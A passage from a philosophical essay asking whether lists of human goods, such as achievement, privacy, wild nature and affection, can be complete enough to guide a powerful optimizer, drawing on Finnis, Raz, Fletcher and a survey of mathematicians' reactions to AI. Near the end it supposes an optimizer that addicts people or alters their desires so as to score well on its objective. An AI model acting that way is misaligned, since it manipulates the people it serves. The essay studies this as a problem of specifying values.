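The survey offers some evidence about whether people value solving a problem apart from having the answer. In *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, Romero (2026) reports from the survey's charts that 86 of the 264 respondents (about a third) would be very unhappy if AI solved a problem they had worked on, and only 6 (about 2%) would be very happy. Romero also reports that 77% felt less motivated to do research because of AI, and 10% felt more motivated.

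These reactions are about careers as well as achievement. Brandenberger and colleagues found that 69.9% of respondents now thought they were less likely to stay in academic mathematics, and many wrote about funding and jobs. A student who would hate to see AI solve her problem may be thinking of the publication she would lose. The survey spread informally, through department mailing lists and group chats, and nearly all the answers came in before OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions on October 6. We therefore can't use it to estimate how common any of these attitudes is among mathematicians in general.

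Better evidence comes from a single comment by someone who had used AI to answer several research questions. They were excited to see and understand the solutions, but they missed the struggle, which had been fun and had led to deep understanding. This complaint would still make sense if nobody's job were at risk.

Others don't feel the loss. One respondent wrote, "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine." Another thought that anyone who gives up mathematics because AI is better at it can't really believe that mathematics is beautiful in itself. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (Baker, 2026), an experienced mathematician who has used AI to prove new theorems calls it "a fantastic tool" at this stage of his career. It may be easier to feel this way after many years of proving theorems without AI.

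### Are opportunities enough?

Sen and Nussbaum have a natural reply, because their theories aim at capabilities. A government has to make sure that people have a real opportunity to climb a mountain, but it doesn't have to give anyone the achievement of climbing one. An optimizer could also provide the opportunity and leave the climbing to people.

This works well for the climb. A rescue helicopter at base camp doesn't stop anyone from climbing, and the climber can ask the pilot not to come unless she is about to die. If she fears losing her nerve, she can ask him to ignore her when she begs for a lift. It takes some willpower to keep going when you could stop at any time, so an available helper might make the climb a slightly greater achievement.

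The freedom to refuse help is less useful when other people need the result. Suppose a doctor wants to diagnose her patients unaided, but a machine makes half as many mistakes. She can refuse its help, but her patients would then suffer twice as many mistakes for the sake of her achievement. A decent doctor would use the machine, so although she still has the opportunity to rely on her own judgment, she can't take it with a clear conscience.

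Competition can have a similar effect. One of the mathematicians would strongly prefer never to use AI, but feels pressure to use it because others are working faster with it. The opportunity to work without AI is not a very good one if taking it may end your career.

The chance to be the first to prove a theorem disappears once someone proves it, although anyone can still prove it again without looking up the answer. One respondent was excited by how much AI would let people learn, but disappointed about all the problems "I'll never have the chance to be the one to solve". The optimizer can preserve the chance of a first discovery only by leaving the problem unsolved. Keeping the answer in a sealed envelope wouldn't help, because the AI would already have found it.

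### A life of games

Suits, who defined games by their unnecessary obstacles, imagined a utopia in *The Grasshopper* (1978) where machines provide everything people want and there is nothing left to discover. One inhabitant, John Striver, is bored and wants to build a house, although he could have one instantly. Another, William Seeker, wants to do scientific research, although the computers already hold the answers. Suits says that both are now playing games, since they choose obstacles they could avoid. He thinks people in utopia would spend their lives playing games, and that this is the ideal of existence.

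His book ends with a less cheerful vision. The Strivers and Seekers decide that a life of only games is hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better and that long-solved problems need solving again, and eventually they ban the computers.

Some mathematicians have started to choose difficulty in this way. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) respect the decision of "AI-vegan" mathematicians, who prefer to work without AI. The same term came up at an MIT discussion described by Chu (2026) in *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future*. These mathematicians may also have ethical reasons, so they aren't all avoiding AI just for the difficulty.

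Bradford's theory gives a lot of value to difficulty that is chosen rather than necessary. She points out that people bake bread and brew beer at home when they could easily buy better, which suggests that they value doing difficult things for their own sake. Climbing Everest was never necessary, so mountaineers lose little in Suits's utopia, but medical researchers lose more. Someone who rediscovers the polio vaccine for fun may exercise as much will and reason as its inventors did, but no game can replace the part of the original achievement's value that came from saving lives.

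Still, nobody should want polio back so that researchers can have better achievements. An optimizer that can cure a disease should do so rather than leave it for people to cure, because the cure matters more than the lost achievement. A pluralist can say this without denying that something has been lost.

Etingof and Gerovitch suggest a less artificial goal. They want mathematicians to care less about priority and publication, and more about understanding, judgment and communication. Even if an AI proves every theorem, a student who wants to understand one has to follow it herself. The difficulty isn't a rule she has adopted to make things interesting. A good teacher can reduce it, but can't understand the theorem for her.

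Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a world in which even this may no longer be true. In his "solved world", technology has reached its limits and can easily alter minds. A pill replaces exercise, and a machine could put knowledge directly into someone's brain. Paid work has disappeared, and so has the practical reason for many leisure activities. Bostrom argues that much of value would survive. People could still have pleasure, experiences of beauty and truth, and activities they enjoy for their own sake. They could also set themselves artificial purposes, as players of games do.

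He adds that ties to other people and to traditions could create purposes that aren't artificial. For example, a man might ask his granddaughter to light a candle on his grave every year. A robot could light it more reliably, but then she wouldn't have done what he asked. The task is easy, but only she can do it, and she didn't invent it to give herself something to do. There may be many such tasks in a solved world, though they probably wouldn't satisfy someone who had hoped to cure a disease.

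### Leaving people real problems

In a series of posts on "fun theory" (2008–2009), Yudkowsky argued that a good future should contain real challenges, not just games, and that people should shape their own lives. In *Amputation of Destiny* he complains that the vastly superior AIs in the Culture, the civilization of Iain M. Banks's novels, make its humans seem unimportant. In *Free to Optimize* he suggests that a powerful AI might improve the background rules of the world and then let people work out the consequences for themselves, instead of steering each person's life towards the best result.

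On Everest, the AI might make sure nobody dies from a fall, but it wouldn't carry anyone to the top. People who wanted to reach the summit would have to climb, and some would fail.

Leaving people real problems to solve preserves more than Suits's utopia does, but people can fail to solve them, and then somebody suffers. The theologian John Hick defended God's permission of suffering partly by arguing that people couldn't develop courage or compassion in a world without real dangers. Critics reply that this hardly justifies a child's leukemia. The same objection applies equally to an optimizer that could cure the child but leaves her ill as a challenge for her doctors.

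The better candidates are problems whose solution consists in people's own activity, such as making a marriage work or deciding together how to run a town. An optimizer that settled the town's disputes overnight would leave the citizens with good rules that they hadn't made. If it leaves the disputes to the citizens, they may handle them badly, but they can usually live with the results, and the optimizer can step in before the disputes turn violent.

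### An omission or a limit?

Frankena's list includes achievement, freedom, self-expression and virtue. Finnis and Nussbaum have no separate entry for achievement, though play and practical reason cover some of it. If that is a gap, adding "achievement" to their lists would close it. But the optimizer still couldn't give the student her own proof. In the model, an objective that correctly counts achievement and nothing else scores 0.31 out of 1, and adding more entries wouldn't raise the score.

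This is mainly a limit on what anyone can do for someone else, and it applies equally to complete and incomplete lists. An objective can still describe these goods. Sen's comprehensive outcomes include how things came about, so an optimizer could score a proof by who found it, and would then have a reason to let people find it themselves. It could improve their chances, but it couldn't guarantee their success without taking over.

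The omission objection applies if an entry on the list describes only results. An optimizer that lists "achievement" but measures it by theorems proved or summits reached omits how the result came about, which is what makes achievement worth listing, so it will do everything itself. An optimizer that included this history would teach a woman to climb, then check her ropes and wait at base camp while she climbed. If she turned back below the summit, the optimizer wouldn't have made a mistake.

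## Has history revealed goods that earlier lists omitted?

In the *Rhetoric* (fourth century BCE), Aristotle listed the parts of happiness: good birth, many friends, good friends, wealth, good children, many children, a happy old age, health, beauty, strength, large stature, athletic ability, fame, honor, good luck and virtue. The list does not include privacy, being true to oneself or wild nature, all of which many people now care about deeply.

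The inductive argument for the omission objection generalizes from such cases. Thoughtful people in the past left out goods we now consider basic, and we are not obviously wiser than they were, so we have probably left some out too. If the argument works, a critic can reasonably believe that a list is incomplete without being able to name the missing good.

An old list can lack a good for many reasons. Aristotle's list in the *Rhetoric* omits knowledge, though he ranked contemplation above every other activity in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. The *Rhetoric* is a handbook for public speakers, and he was telling them what audiences want. Only when people really overlooked a good does its absence from an old list support the induction that current lists omit goods too.

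### Privacy

In December 1890, the Boston lawyers Brandeis and Warren proposed a new legal right in *The Right to Privacy*. They started from the old principle that the law protects people and their property, and argued that courts have to redefine this protection from time to time. According to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Louis Brandeis Co-Authors Pioneering Article*, they were mainly concerned with photographers and gossip columns. The idea grew, and in 1965 the Supreme Court recognized a constitutional right to privacy. Finnis, Frankena and Nussbaum all wrote their lists after that, and none of the lists has an entry for privacy.

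Perhaps privacy was always good for people, and lawyers helped discover it. Perhaps modern ways of living created this good, in which case a medieval family sleeping in one room was not missing it. Or perhaps "privacy" is a new name for something people had always valued.

Brandeis and Warren's explanation is closest to the second of these. In the article they wrote that life had grown more intense as civilization advanced, and that cultured people minded publicity more than their ancestors had. Both changes made time alone and out of public view "more essential to the individual". On this account, people used to need privacy less, so earlier lawyers hadn't overlooked it.

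Other evidence suggests that some apparently new goods, such as privacy, are old ones renamed. The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from about 200 CE, forbids a person to open a window directly opposite a neighbor's window in a shared courtyard. In 1975 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that the right to privacy is only a cluster of other rights, such as the right that nobody look at your body or possessions without permission.

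Suppose a man secretly films his neighbor in her home for years. He never shows anyone the footage, and she never finds out. Her friendships, choices and peace of mind are unaffected. If her life is still worse for it, privacy is good in itself and the modern lists omit it. But people could have reached that conclusion in 200 CE, so the case is better evidence that our lists have a gap than that the value of privacy was discovered in 1890.

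### Autonomy and authenticity

In *The Invention of Autonomy* (1998), the historian of philosophy J. B. Schneewind described how European thinkers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries gradually came to see morality as self-government rather than obedience. Kant took this furthest by arguing that we are bound only by laws we give ourselves. His claim was about morality, and it took further steps to get from there to the modern idea that people should choose their own careers, spouses and beliefs.

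Authenticity is newer still. Charles Taylor traced it in *The Ethics of Authenticity* (1991) to the late eighteenth century, when writers such as Johann Gottfried Herder suggested that each person has an original way of being human. Taylor claimed that nobody before then had thought that differences between people had this kind of moral importance.

A stonemason in 1300 might have taken up his father's trade, as everyone expected, and never wondered whether it expressed who he was. If authenticity was always good, his life lacked something important that neither he nor his priest could have named. But if authenticity exists only where people already think of themselves as having an inner self to express, he wasn't missing anything, just as he wasn't missing a good chess score if nobody in his village played.

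A defender of Finnis can say that practical reasonableness already covers autonomy and authenticity, since it includes directing one's own life. This is plausible for autonomy but less so for authenticity, because a person can reason carefully about how to live and sensibly decide to do what everyone expects.

### Wild nature and animals

William Bradford, an early governor of the Plymouth colony, remembered the coast where the colonists landed in 1620 as a "hideous and desolate wilderness". In 1964 the United States Congress passed the Wilderness Act, which protected about nine million acres from roads and buildings. This change in attitude looks like the discovery of a good, but scarcity and safety could also explain it. The colonists had more wilderness than they could use and it was likely to kill them, whereas by 1964 Americans were safe from it and had little left.

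The discovery, if it was one, was also local, since the Chinese poet Xie Lingyun was writing admiringly about mountains and rivers in the early fifth century.

A stronger claim is that wild nature has value whether or not anyone enjoys it. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last man on Earth destroying every living thing around him before he dies. Routley thought this would be wrong, although no person would be worse off, and concluded that Western ethics needed a new principle. Anyone who agrees has found a good that Frankena's list leaves out.

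Concern for animals is a different kind of change because it applies the existing list to more beings rather than adding a good to it. Jeremy Bentham already thought pain was bad when he pointed out in 1789 that animals feel it, asking whether they can suffer rather than whether they can reason or talk. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery each year, perhaps enough to outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being over the last few centuries. An optimizer with a perfect list could also neglect animals, on a larger scale, if it applied the list only to humans.

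### Babies with food but little affection

Planners sometimes have to list what people need and then provide it, which is close to the situation the omission objection describes. Orphanages are a well-known example. In the mid-1940s the psychoanalyst René Spitz compared babies in two institutions. According to the European Forum for Restorative Justice, 220 were in the nursery of a women's prison, where their mothers could look after them, and 91 were in a foundling home, where their families had abandoned them. Both groups had adequate food, hygiene and medical care.

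The foundlings' average developmental score fell from 124 in the first months to 72 by the end of the first year, on a scale where 100 is normal for a baby's age. The prison babies' average stayed slightly above 100. By the end of their second year, 34 of the 91 foundlings had died.

The psychiatrist John Bowlby reviewed this and similar research for the World Health Organization in *Maternal Care and Mental Health* (1951). He concluded that a young child needs a warm, continuous relationship with a mother or a permanent substitute, and compared a mother's love to vitamins. One of his sources was his own study of 44 young thieves. Of the 14 he classified as "affectionless", 12 had been separated from their mothers for a long time in early childhood, compared with 5 of the other 30.

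Bowlby also relied on the psychologist William Goldfarb, whose *Effects of Psychological Deprivation in Infancy and Subsequent Stimulation* (1945) compared 15 children from an institution with 15 who had grown up in foster homes. Goldfarb matched the groups for age, sex and time in care, but their mothers came from different backgrounds.

Critics found many faults in this work. The psychologist Samuel Pinneau complained in 1955 that Spitz hadn't said where his institutions were, and that his two groups might have differed from the start. Besides lacking affection, the foundlings had few toys and almost nothing to look at, because the staff hung sheets over the sides of their cots. Bowlby had judged for himself which of his thieves were affectionless. In *Maternal Deprivation Reassessed* (1972), the psychiatrist Michael Rutter argued that "maternal deprivation" mixed up several problems, such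 as losing a parent, never forming a bond with one, and having too little to see and do.

A later experiment avoided the worst of these faults. Researchers in Bucharest took 136 young children from institutions and assigned half of them at random to foster families. At four and a half, the fostered children had an average IQ of 81 and the others 73. Foster families provide conversation and toys as well as affection, so even this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of love. But it leaves little doubt that the institutions had omitted something important.

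But the affection they omitted was a means to goods they were already trying to provide. Spitz and Bowlby counted deaths, delays and disorders. An optimizer with only health on its list would learn from the same figures that babies need affection, and would supply it until it found a substitute. To show that affection is good in itself, we would have to imagine a drug that let unloved babies grow up healthy and clever, and ask whether they had still missed something. Most of us would say yes, and Frankena includes love and affection on his list.

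General ignorance doesn't explain the planners' mistake. As Rowold recounts, the word "hospitalism" dates from the end of the nineteenth century, and by 1945 doctors had been arguing for decades about whether institutions could care for babies. The New York pediatrician Henry Dwight Chapin believed that a hospital was no better for a child than the slum the child came from, according to Gray (1989), in *Henry Dwight Chapin*. A good can be familiar to every mother in the city and still be missing from the list an institution works from. The gap may also be hard to see. Freud and Burlingham (1944), in *Infants Without Families*, noted that institution children looked much like middle-class children to a superficial observer.

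### Cities with four functions

In 1933 an international congress of modern architects agreed on principles that Le Corbusier published ten years later as the Athens Charter. The architects held that a city had four functions: housing, work, recreation and traffic. Planners were to give each its own space, with sunlight and greenery around the housing. For people in damp, crowded slums this was a real improvement.

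Jane Jacobs attacked this kind of planning in *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* (1961). She described a housing project in East Harlem whose tenants hated its large lawn. One tenant said the planners had knocked down people's homes and scattered their friends, leaving nowhere nearby to get a coffee or a newspaper, or to borrow fifty cents. Important visitors would look at the grass and say, "Isn't it wonderful! Now the poor have everything!"

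In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), James C. Scott made a similar case about Brasília, the new capital that Brazil built from nothing. People who moved there missed the street corners and crowds of older cities. By 1980, three-quarters of the population lived in settlements that the planners hadn't anticipated, while the planned city held less than half its intended population. Poverty explains much of this, since the workers who built the capital had no place in its official housing, so their settlements don't prove that they disliked the plan.

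The tenants in East Harlem had lost what might be called "street life," but adding it to the charter as a fifth function would not have met Jacobs's main objection, which was to separating the functions. Shops, homes and workplaces on the same street keep it busy all day, which makes it safe and lets neighbors get to know one another. A planner who gave street life its own zone, a mile from the housing, would have repeated the separation she objected to. Some goods exist only when others occur together, as Ross thought love did, and adding a good to a list doesn't specify how an optimizer should combine them.

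### Williams's argument

The philosopher Evan Williams makes the general induction explicit in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015). He argues that almost every society has done terrible things on a large scale while believing it was in the right. The Romans congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while still keeping slaves and crucifying people. They didn't see how much they were still doing wrong, and Williams thinks we are in the same position. He admits that some generation may eventually get everything right, but he expects the generation before it to have got nearly everything right, and our parents' generation didn't.

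He also argues from probability. If you are 95% sure that each of 15 current practices isn't a moral catastrophe, and the 15 judgments are independent, you should be about 46% sure (0.95<sup>15</sup>) that none of them is a catastrophe.

Suppose Finnis considers 15 candidates for his list of basic goods, among them humor, solitude, privacy and wild nature, and is 95% sure in each case that he was right to leave it out. If these judgments were independent, he should think it slightly more likely than not that he was wrong about at least one. But they all rest on the same theory of what makes something a basic good, and if that theory is right, most of them are probably right too. In the extreme case, where they are all right or all wrong together, he can still be 95% sure that all 15 omissions are right.

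Williams's historical cases support the omission objection less than they seem to. A Roman who already counted freedom as a good could have seen what was wrong with slavery by recognizing that freedom mattered for slaves as much as for himself. The same is true of most of Williams's cases, including racial segregation and the subjection of women. Even his example of an unnoticed mistake concerns an overlooked being rather than an overlooked good. He suggests that the two halves of a human brain might each be conscious, with one giving orders to the other, in which case America would contain 300 million unsuspected slaves. Someone could accept all of this and still think that philosophers completed the list of goods long ago and that people have repeatedly failed to apply it to everyone it covers.

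### Can a list ever be finished?

An inductive argument of this form sometimes fails. In 1789 the chemist Antoine Lavoisier published a list of 33 elements. It omitted dozens, and every list for more than a century afterwards was also incomplete. A chemist in 1900 could have argued from this that every future list would be incomplete too, but would have been wrong. Chemists found the last stable element, rhenium, in 1925. They could tell they were nearly finished because Henry Moseley's work on X-rays in 1913 and 1914 had allowed them to number the elements and see where the gaps were.

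Nobody has anything like this for goods. We can't even tell whether the rate of discovery is falling. New candidates still appear, such as psychological richness and marriage, which Finnis added to his own list, but most of the recent ones are fairly close to goods that somebody had already named. That might mean little is left to find, or that people tend to look for goods similar to the ones they know.

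Lavoisier's list also included light and heat, which aren't elements. Lists of goods can contain similar mistakes. Few people today would put good birth or large stature on a list of what makes life go well. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that many past societies would be appalled by our loss of honor, warrior virtues and respect for elders. If those societies were wrong, some of our favorite goods may not be goods either, and an optimizer would waste resources on them. If they were right, we have lost sight of goods they recognized.

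### The wandering spotlight

The German philosopher Nicolai Hartmann (1882–1950) expected losses of this kind. He thought that values never change, but that our awareness of them is narrow and shifts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicolai Hartmann* explains this with his image of a spotlight that wanders over the realm of values, so that a culture sees only a small circle of it. The Greeks saw justice, wisdom, courage and self-control, and Christians saw brotherly love. Modern Europeans came to see what he called "personality", the idea that each person has a unique ideal character to live up to, which resembles Taylor's authenticity. Hartmann found some of the modern values so new that they were hard to name.

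In *Moral Values*, the second volume of his *Ethics* (1926), Hartmann describes our knowledge of how values are structured as still "in a rudimentary stage". He holds that we reach the realm of values only through whichever groups of values happen to be accessible.

If he is right, later lists needn't be more complete than earlier ones, because when attention shifts without widening, people overlook as much as before. Historians could reduce the problem by collecting the goods that people in each period recognized, much as Frankena collected candidates from other philosophers, though this wouldn't help with goods that nobody has recognized yet.

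We would have the same historical evidence if, contrary to Hartmann, there were no unchanging values and people had simply come to care about different things. Historians can show that Europeans started to prize authenticity around 1800, but not that authenticity had been good all along.

### Goods that don't exist yet

In *The Practice of Value*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz (2001) holds that some goods are new, because certain values come into existence only when a social practice sustains them. Roughly, a practice sustains a value when people act as the value would lead them to because they believe doing so is worthwhile. Nobody could write a good opera before there was opera. It would be odd to say that the excellence of Haydn's string quartets had always existed and that Haydn was the first to notice it. Raz thinks the same is true of intimate friendship, whose emotions and customs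 people learn from their society.

This doesn't make values a matter of opinion. A practice is necessary for such a value but not sufficient, since a whole society can sustain a practice that is worthless or cruel. Once such a value exists, it outlasts the practice, so tragedies can still be good or bad long after the Greeks who staged the first ones died.

The omission objection is strongest if practices create new goods. In that case, no list written today could be complete even in principle, because some of the goods that belong on it don't exist yet. Aristotle, for example, couldn't have listed the excellence of opera however long he reflected, because there was no opera. The objection is weaker if people discover goods that were always there. Today's lists would then probably be incomplete, but someone might write a complete one eventually. If new goods are only old ones under new names,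 history gives the objection no support.

However, Raz makes exceptions for sensory pleasures, the beauty of nature, the value of people themselves, and many values that make others possible, such as freedom. He still thinks that all the goods that can give a life meaning depend directly or indirectly on social practices.

Raz also concedes that the claim is less convincing for general values than for specific ones. A defender of Finnis can therefore say that opera falls under aesthetic experience, which was already on the list. Raz would answer that naming the general values in an opera or a romantic comedy doesn't fully explain what is good about it, because each genre combines those values in its own way. New practices can also change the general values they grow out of, a process Raz calls the "speciation of values" in *Value, Respect, and Attachment*.

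Suppose someone in Florence had switched on an optimizer in 1590, a few years before the first operas, and its list of goods included aesthetic experience. If it was looking for new kinds of beauty, it might have invented opera. But if it judged beauty by the best standards of the day, it would have scored an early opera as a play or as a set of songs, and marked it down for the singing or the plot. Those standards were made for other genres, and as Raz points out, features that make a building a good Byzantine church would make it a bad Gothic one. The optimizer would have filled Florence with superb plays and madrigals, and the few musicians experimenting with opera would never have had an audience.

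It is debatable whether this would be a loss. Raz doesn't think anything is wasted merely because something valuable could have existed and doesn't, and the Florentines would have had no reason to complain. But their lives would have been poorer than they could have been, and the difference would have grown as the novel, jazz and film also failed to appear.

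## Would explaining why things are good complete the list?

Moseley's work helped chemists find the missing elements because it showed them what distinguishes one element from another. If we knew what makes friendship and knowledge good, perhaps we could find missing goods in a similar way, and even predict an art form like opera before anyone had invented it.

Roger Crisp distinguishes enumerative theories of well-being, which list the things that are good for people, from explanatory theories, which explain why those things are good for them. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Well-Being*, he illustrates the difference with hedonism. Two people may agree that only pleasure is good, while one thinks it is good because it is pleasant and the other because it fulfils human nature.

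Fletcher's *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (2013) compares the Ten Commandments with the divine command theory. The Commandments list things that are wrong, and the theory explains that they are wrong because God forbids them. The list alone doesn't show whether there should be an eleventh commandment. Someone who accepts the theory can work that out, but only by finding out what else God forbids.

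Fletcher uses the distinction to sort theories of well-being. He counts hedonism as a list with one item. Desire theories, on which things are good for a person because she desires them, are purely explanatory. A desire theorist could add that all and only the things a person desires are good for her, but Fletcher calls this addition "a spare wheel", because we still have to find out what she desires.

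Woodard (2012), in *Classifying theories of welfare*, sorts the answers to Crisp's two questions separately. He finds four kinds of explanation:

- Subjective explanations appeal only to the person's own attitudes.
- Objective explanations appeal to objective values, perhaps along with other things.
- Naturalist explanations avoid objective values but don't rely entirely on attitudes. They might appeal to facts about biological function.
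- On no-answer views, there is no general explanation to find.

He also sorts lists into four kinds, so there are at least sixteen combinations. Two people with identical lists may therefore expect different additions. If both list friendship and health, the one who explains their value by people's desires should look for other things people want, while the one who explains it by biology should look for other things human organisms need. Woodard's example of a no-answer view comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who gives a different reason for each good. Scanlon doubts that all good things share anything that makes them good, so he has no principle from which to derive another.

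### Does a list already explain?

The philosopher Eden Lin denies that theories divide into those that list and those that explain, arguing that every major theory does both. *The Disjunctive Hybrid Theory of Prudential Value* (Van Weelden 2017) sets out the argument. Suppose a list contains pleasure and knowledge, and someone asks why it is good for you to know the Pythagorean theorem. It is good for you because it is a case of knowing something. The entry "knowledge" explains why a huge number of particular facts are good for you, and "pleasure" explains others. A desire theory does the same with a single entry.

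If the only explanation of why something is good is that it is an instance of an item on the list, we can't use such explanations to find items the list omits. For example, we can't infer from "it's good because it's knowledge" that humor is good too.

But Lin's argument leaves room for a deeper explanation. In *Explanatory perfectionism*, Prinzing accepts the argument and then asks why being knowledge makes something good. He compares this to asking why a liquid boils at 100°C. The answer "because it is water" is informative, but we would still like to know why water boils at that temperature.

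Some deeper explanations don't help us find omissions. Van Weelden suggests that a list theorist could explain why each entry is good by saying that it has value that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. To apply this explanation to humor, we would already have to know whether humor has such value.

A more informative principle might also commit pluralists to monism. In *Monism and pluralism*, Lin (2015) defines a monist as someone who thinks that whenever two things are basically good for you, the explanation is the same. Similarly, in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, Rice (2013) describes the objective list theory as pluralistic because it doesn't identify an underlying feature that the goods share. By these definitions, a philosopher who derives eighteen goods from one principle is still a monist.

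### The charge of arbitrariness

Critics complain that a list without a principle is arbitrary because it gives no reason to include pleasure, knowledge and achievement but leave out virtue and meaning. Fletcher answers that "all explanation stops somewhere". Hedonists can't say anything informative about why pleasure is good, and desire theorists can't say why getting what we desire is good, so list theorists are no worse off.

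This may satisfy a list theorist arguing with a hedonist, but it doesn't answer the omission objection. The fact that nobody can explain why pleasure is good gives us no reason to think a list is complete. Van Weelden adds that without an explanation, people who disagree about an entry may have no principled way to resolve their disagreement.

Fletcher's own list is achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. He tests for omissions much as Ross did, but compares two people instead of two universes. Suppose two sisters have equal amounts of all six goods, but only one ever walks in a wild forest. If her life seems better, that is some evidence that contact with wild nature belongs on the list. He tests existing entries in a similar way, for example by imagining that one person has an extra friendship and asking whether her life is better for it.

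He accepts that these judgments can mislead us, because we may be thinking of the forest's usefulness, or another entry on the list may already cover what is good about the forest. He suggests, for example, that whenever knowledge seems good for someone, achievement or virtue may account for it. He hasn't yet applied the test to autonomy, aesthetic appreciation, love or freedom. Like Ross's comparisons, the test can't supply new candidates, so an explanation of why things are good would be most useful if it could supply them.

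### Looking for wild nature

A city could have good hospitals, lively neighborhoods and beautiful gardens, but no wild land that anyone can reach. Its people could still have plenty of everything on Fletcher's list. Which explanations of why those things are good would lead a planner to notice that contact with wild nature is missing?

Perfectionists hold that things are good for us because they fulfil or develop our nature. On this basis, Prinzing lists health because we are organisms, and happiness, success in pursuing our goals, and close relationships because we are emotional, rational and social beings. To find an omission, a perfectionist looks for a part of human nature that no entry develops. A perfectionist could easily argue for adding novelty by pointing to our curiosity, but wild nature is harder to argue for. One perfectionist might say that our senses and bodies evolved outdoors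 and need wild places to develop fully. Another might agree with Oderberg that no human capacity is directed at nature as such, and add that a garden and a climbing wall exercise the same abilities as wild places do.

The planner needs to know which capacities count, and Van Weelden argues that nobody has a good way of choosing them. If the ones that matter are distinctively human, they may include the capacity for willful cruelty, and reasoning would no longer be good for us if we discovered rational aliens. The philosopher Thomas Hurka chooses capacities that are essential to human beings, including theoretical and practical rationality. Van Weelden can see no reason for choosing just these except that they lead to a plausible list. If that is the reason, perfectionists can't use the capacities to show that the list is complete.

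Pain is another problem for perfectionists. Fletcher, in *A Painful End for Perfectionism?*, points out that a toothache exercises our sensory capacities as much as a pleasant massage does. The philosopher Richard Kraut replies that our senses are disordered when we are in pain. That is true of pain in a missing limb, but the nerves are working properly when an injured leg hurts. Bradford, whose theory of achievement also rests on human capacities, has a better answer: pain is bad because it defeats our nearly universal aim of feeling good. Fletcher objects that some creatures might feel pain without having that aim. Newborn babies may be an example.

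Desire theories easily handle part of the planner's problem. If a resident longs for wild land, contact with it is good for her, even if no philosopher has listed it. But children who grow up in the city may never want to see a forest. Crisp's encyclopedia entry describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He can stay in the monastery or become a cook or gardener outside it, and he stays because he has no conception of the other lives.

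A desire theorist could ask what the children would want if they knew what forests were like. Crisp notes that if this makes forests good for children who still don't want them, the theory has become an objective list theory that uses desires as evidence of what belongs on the list.

Desire theories can also include too much. Woodard, in *Hybrid Theories*, discusses Kraut's example of a man who hires workers and a fleet of trucks to knock down as many icicles as possible before they melt. Even if he gets no pleasure from this, a simple desire theory implies that it is good for him, and he might still want to do it if he had more information.

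### Desirable goods

Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, tries to keep the connection with desire without making everything people want good for them. He argues that what the goods on a list have in common is that they are desirable, and he gives five conditions for this:

1. Most people want the good most of the time.
2. Most people who have it welcome it, even if they didn't want it beforehand.
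3. The satisfaction it brings lasts.
4. People who have it without noticing its benefit can come to appreciate it.
5. People miss it deeply when they lose it, even if they never particularly enjoyed it.

Six goods pass: friendship and other close relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy or freedom, and health. Only friendship and achievement are also on Fletcher's list. Reichlin doubts that pleasure belongs, since it usually doesn't bring lasting satisfaction.

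The fifth condition is especially useful for finding goods that people may forget to mention in surveys, such as health and freedom. A planner could ask people who moved to the city from the countryside what they miss, but people born in the city can't miss a forest they never had. Contact with wild nature may also fail the first condition, since many people seem content with a park. Reichlin mentions beautiful natural environments only as a source of aesthetic experience, and the city's gardens provide plenty of that.

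### Hybrid explanations

Hybrid theories combine a person's attitudes with objective value. In the most common kind, something is good for you only if it is objectively good and you engage with it in the right way. Robert Adams and Shelly Kagan require you to enjoy it, while Raz requires you to succeed in pursuing it. On these theories, knocking down icicles does not benefit the man with the trucks, because it has no objective value.

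Requiring both conditions makes it easier to leave goods out. Woodard reports an objection by Brad Hooker, who imagines a man named Ajay with some success in worthwhile pursuits. If Ajay also starts having delightful dreams every night, his life seems to get slightly better, although the dreams aren't a pursuit. In the city, forests would be good only for people who engaged with them, and the planner would still need to know whether contact with forests was objectively good. The theory doesn't settle that question, so its list of objective values can also have gaps.

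According to Van Weelden's "disjunctive" theory, something is good for you if you care about it enough and in the right way, or if it has the right kind of value independently of your attitudes, or both. His example is Evangeline, who has always wanted to meet the actor William Shatner. She would be too nervous to enjoy the meeting, and it would have no independent value, but Van Weelden thinks it would still be good for her because she wants it so much. He also thinks knowledge, virtue and autonomy are good even for someone who doesn't care about them.

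This theory omits the least of those discussed. It covers residents who care about wild land, whatever philosophers think of such land. If contact with wild nature has independent value, the theory also covers the children who have never heard of forests. The planner can still overlook a good, but only if the people concerned don't already care about it.

### The explanation as a target

If a planner worried about gaps gave the optimizer an explanation of why things are good instead of a list, that explanation would become the optimizer's real goal. The optimizer would then treat friendship only as a means, as a happiness maximizer treats freedom. Suppose friendship is on the list because it exercises our social powers. Hard bargaining with strangers might exercise them more, in which case the optimizer would give us endless negotiations instead of evenings with friends. If the goal were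 simply to exercise human capacities, the optimizer would also have no reason to prevent toothache.

The other explanations have similar problems. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but makes you want it very strongly every morning. An optimizer that adds up satisfied desires could addict everybody and supply the drug for free. A desire theorist can give priority to people's desires about their lives as a whole, including the desire not to be an addict, but changing those desires might be easier for the optimizer than satisfying them. It could also meet Reichlin's conditions by altering people until they wanted, enjoyed and deeply missed a cheap gadget.

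If a hybrid theory requires a good to meet both conditions, the optimizer gains nothing by making people want icicles knocked down, but the theory leaves out goods like Ajay's dreams. If either condition is enough, the theory leaves out fewer goods, but the optimizer can pursue whichever condition is easier to satisfy and fill the world with people who get the trivial things it has taught them to want.

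Pluralists therefore face a dilemma. A bare list may omit something important, but a single principle that generates the list brings back the problems that led them to write lists.

Defenders of a principle can reply that these results aren't losses if the principle is correct. If friendship is good only because it exercises our social powers, people who exercise them more by bargaining are better off. This is true, but the principle then has to be exactly right, because a mistaken one can distort every good at once. A list that merely omits wild nature still gives the optimizer a reason to provide friends and good health.

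### Using an explanation as a check

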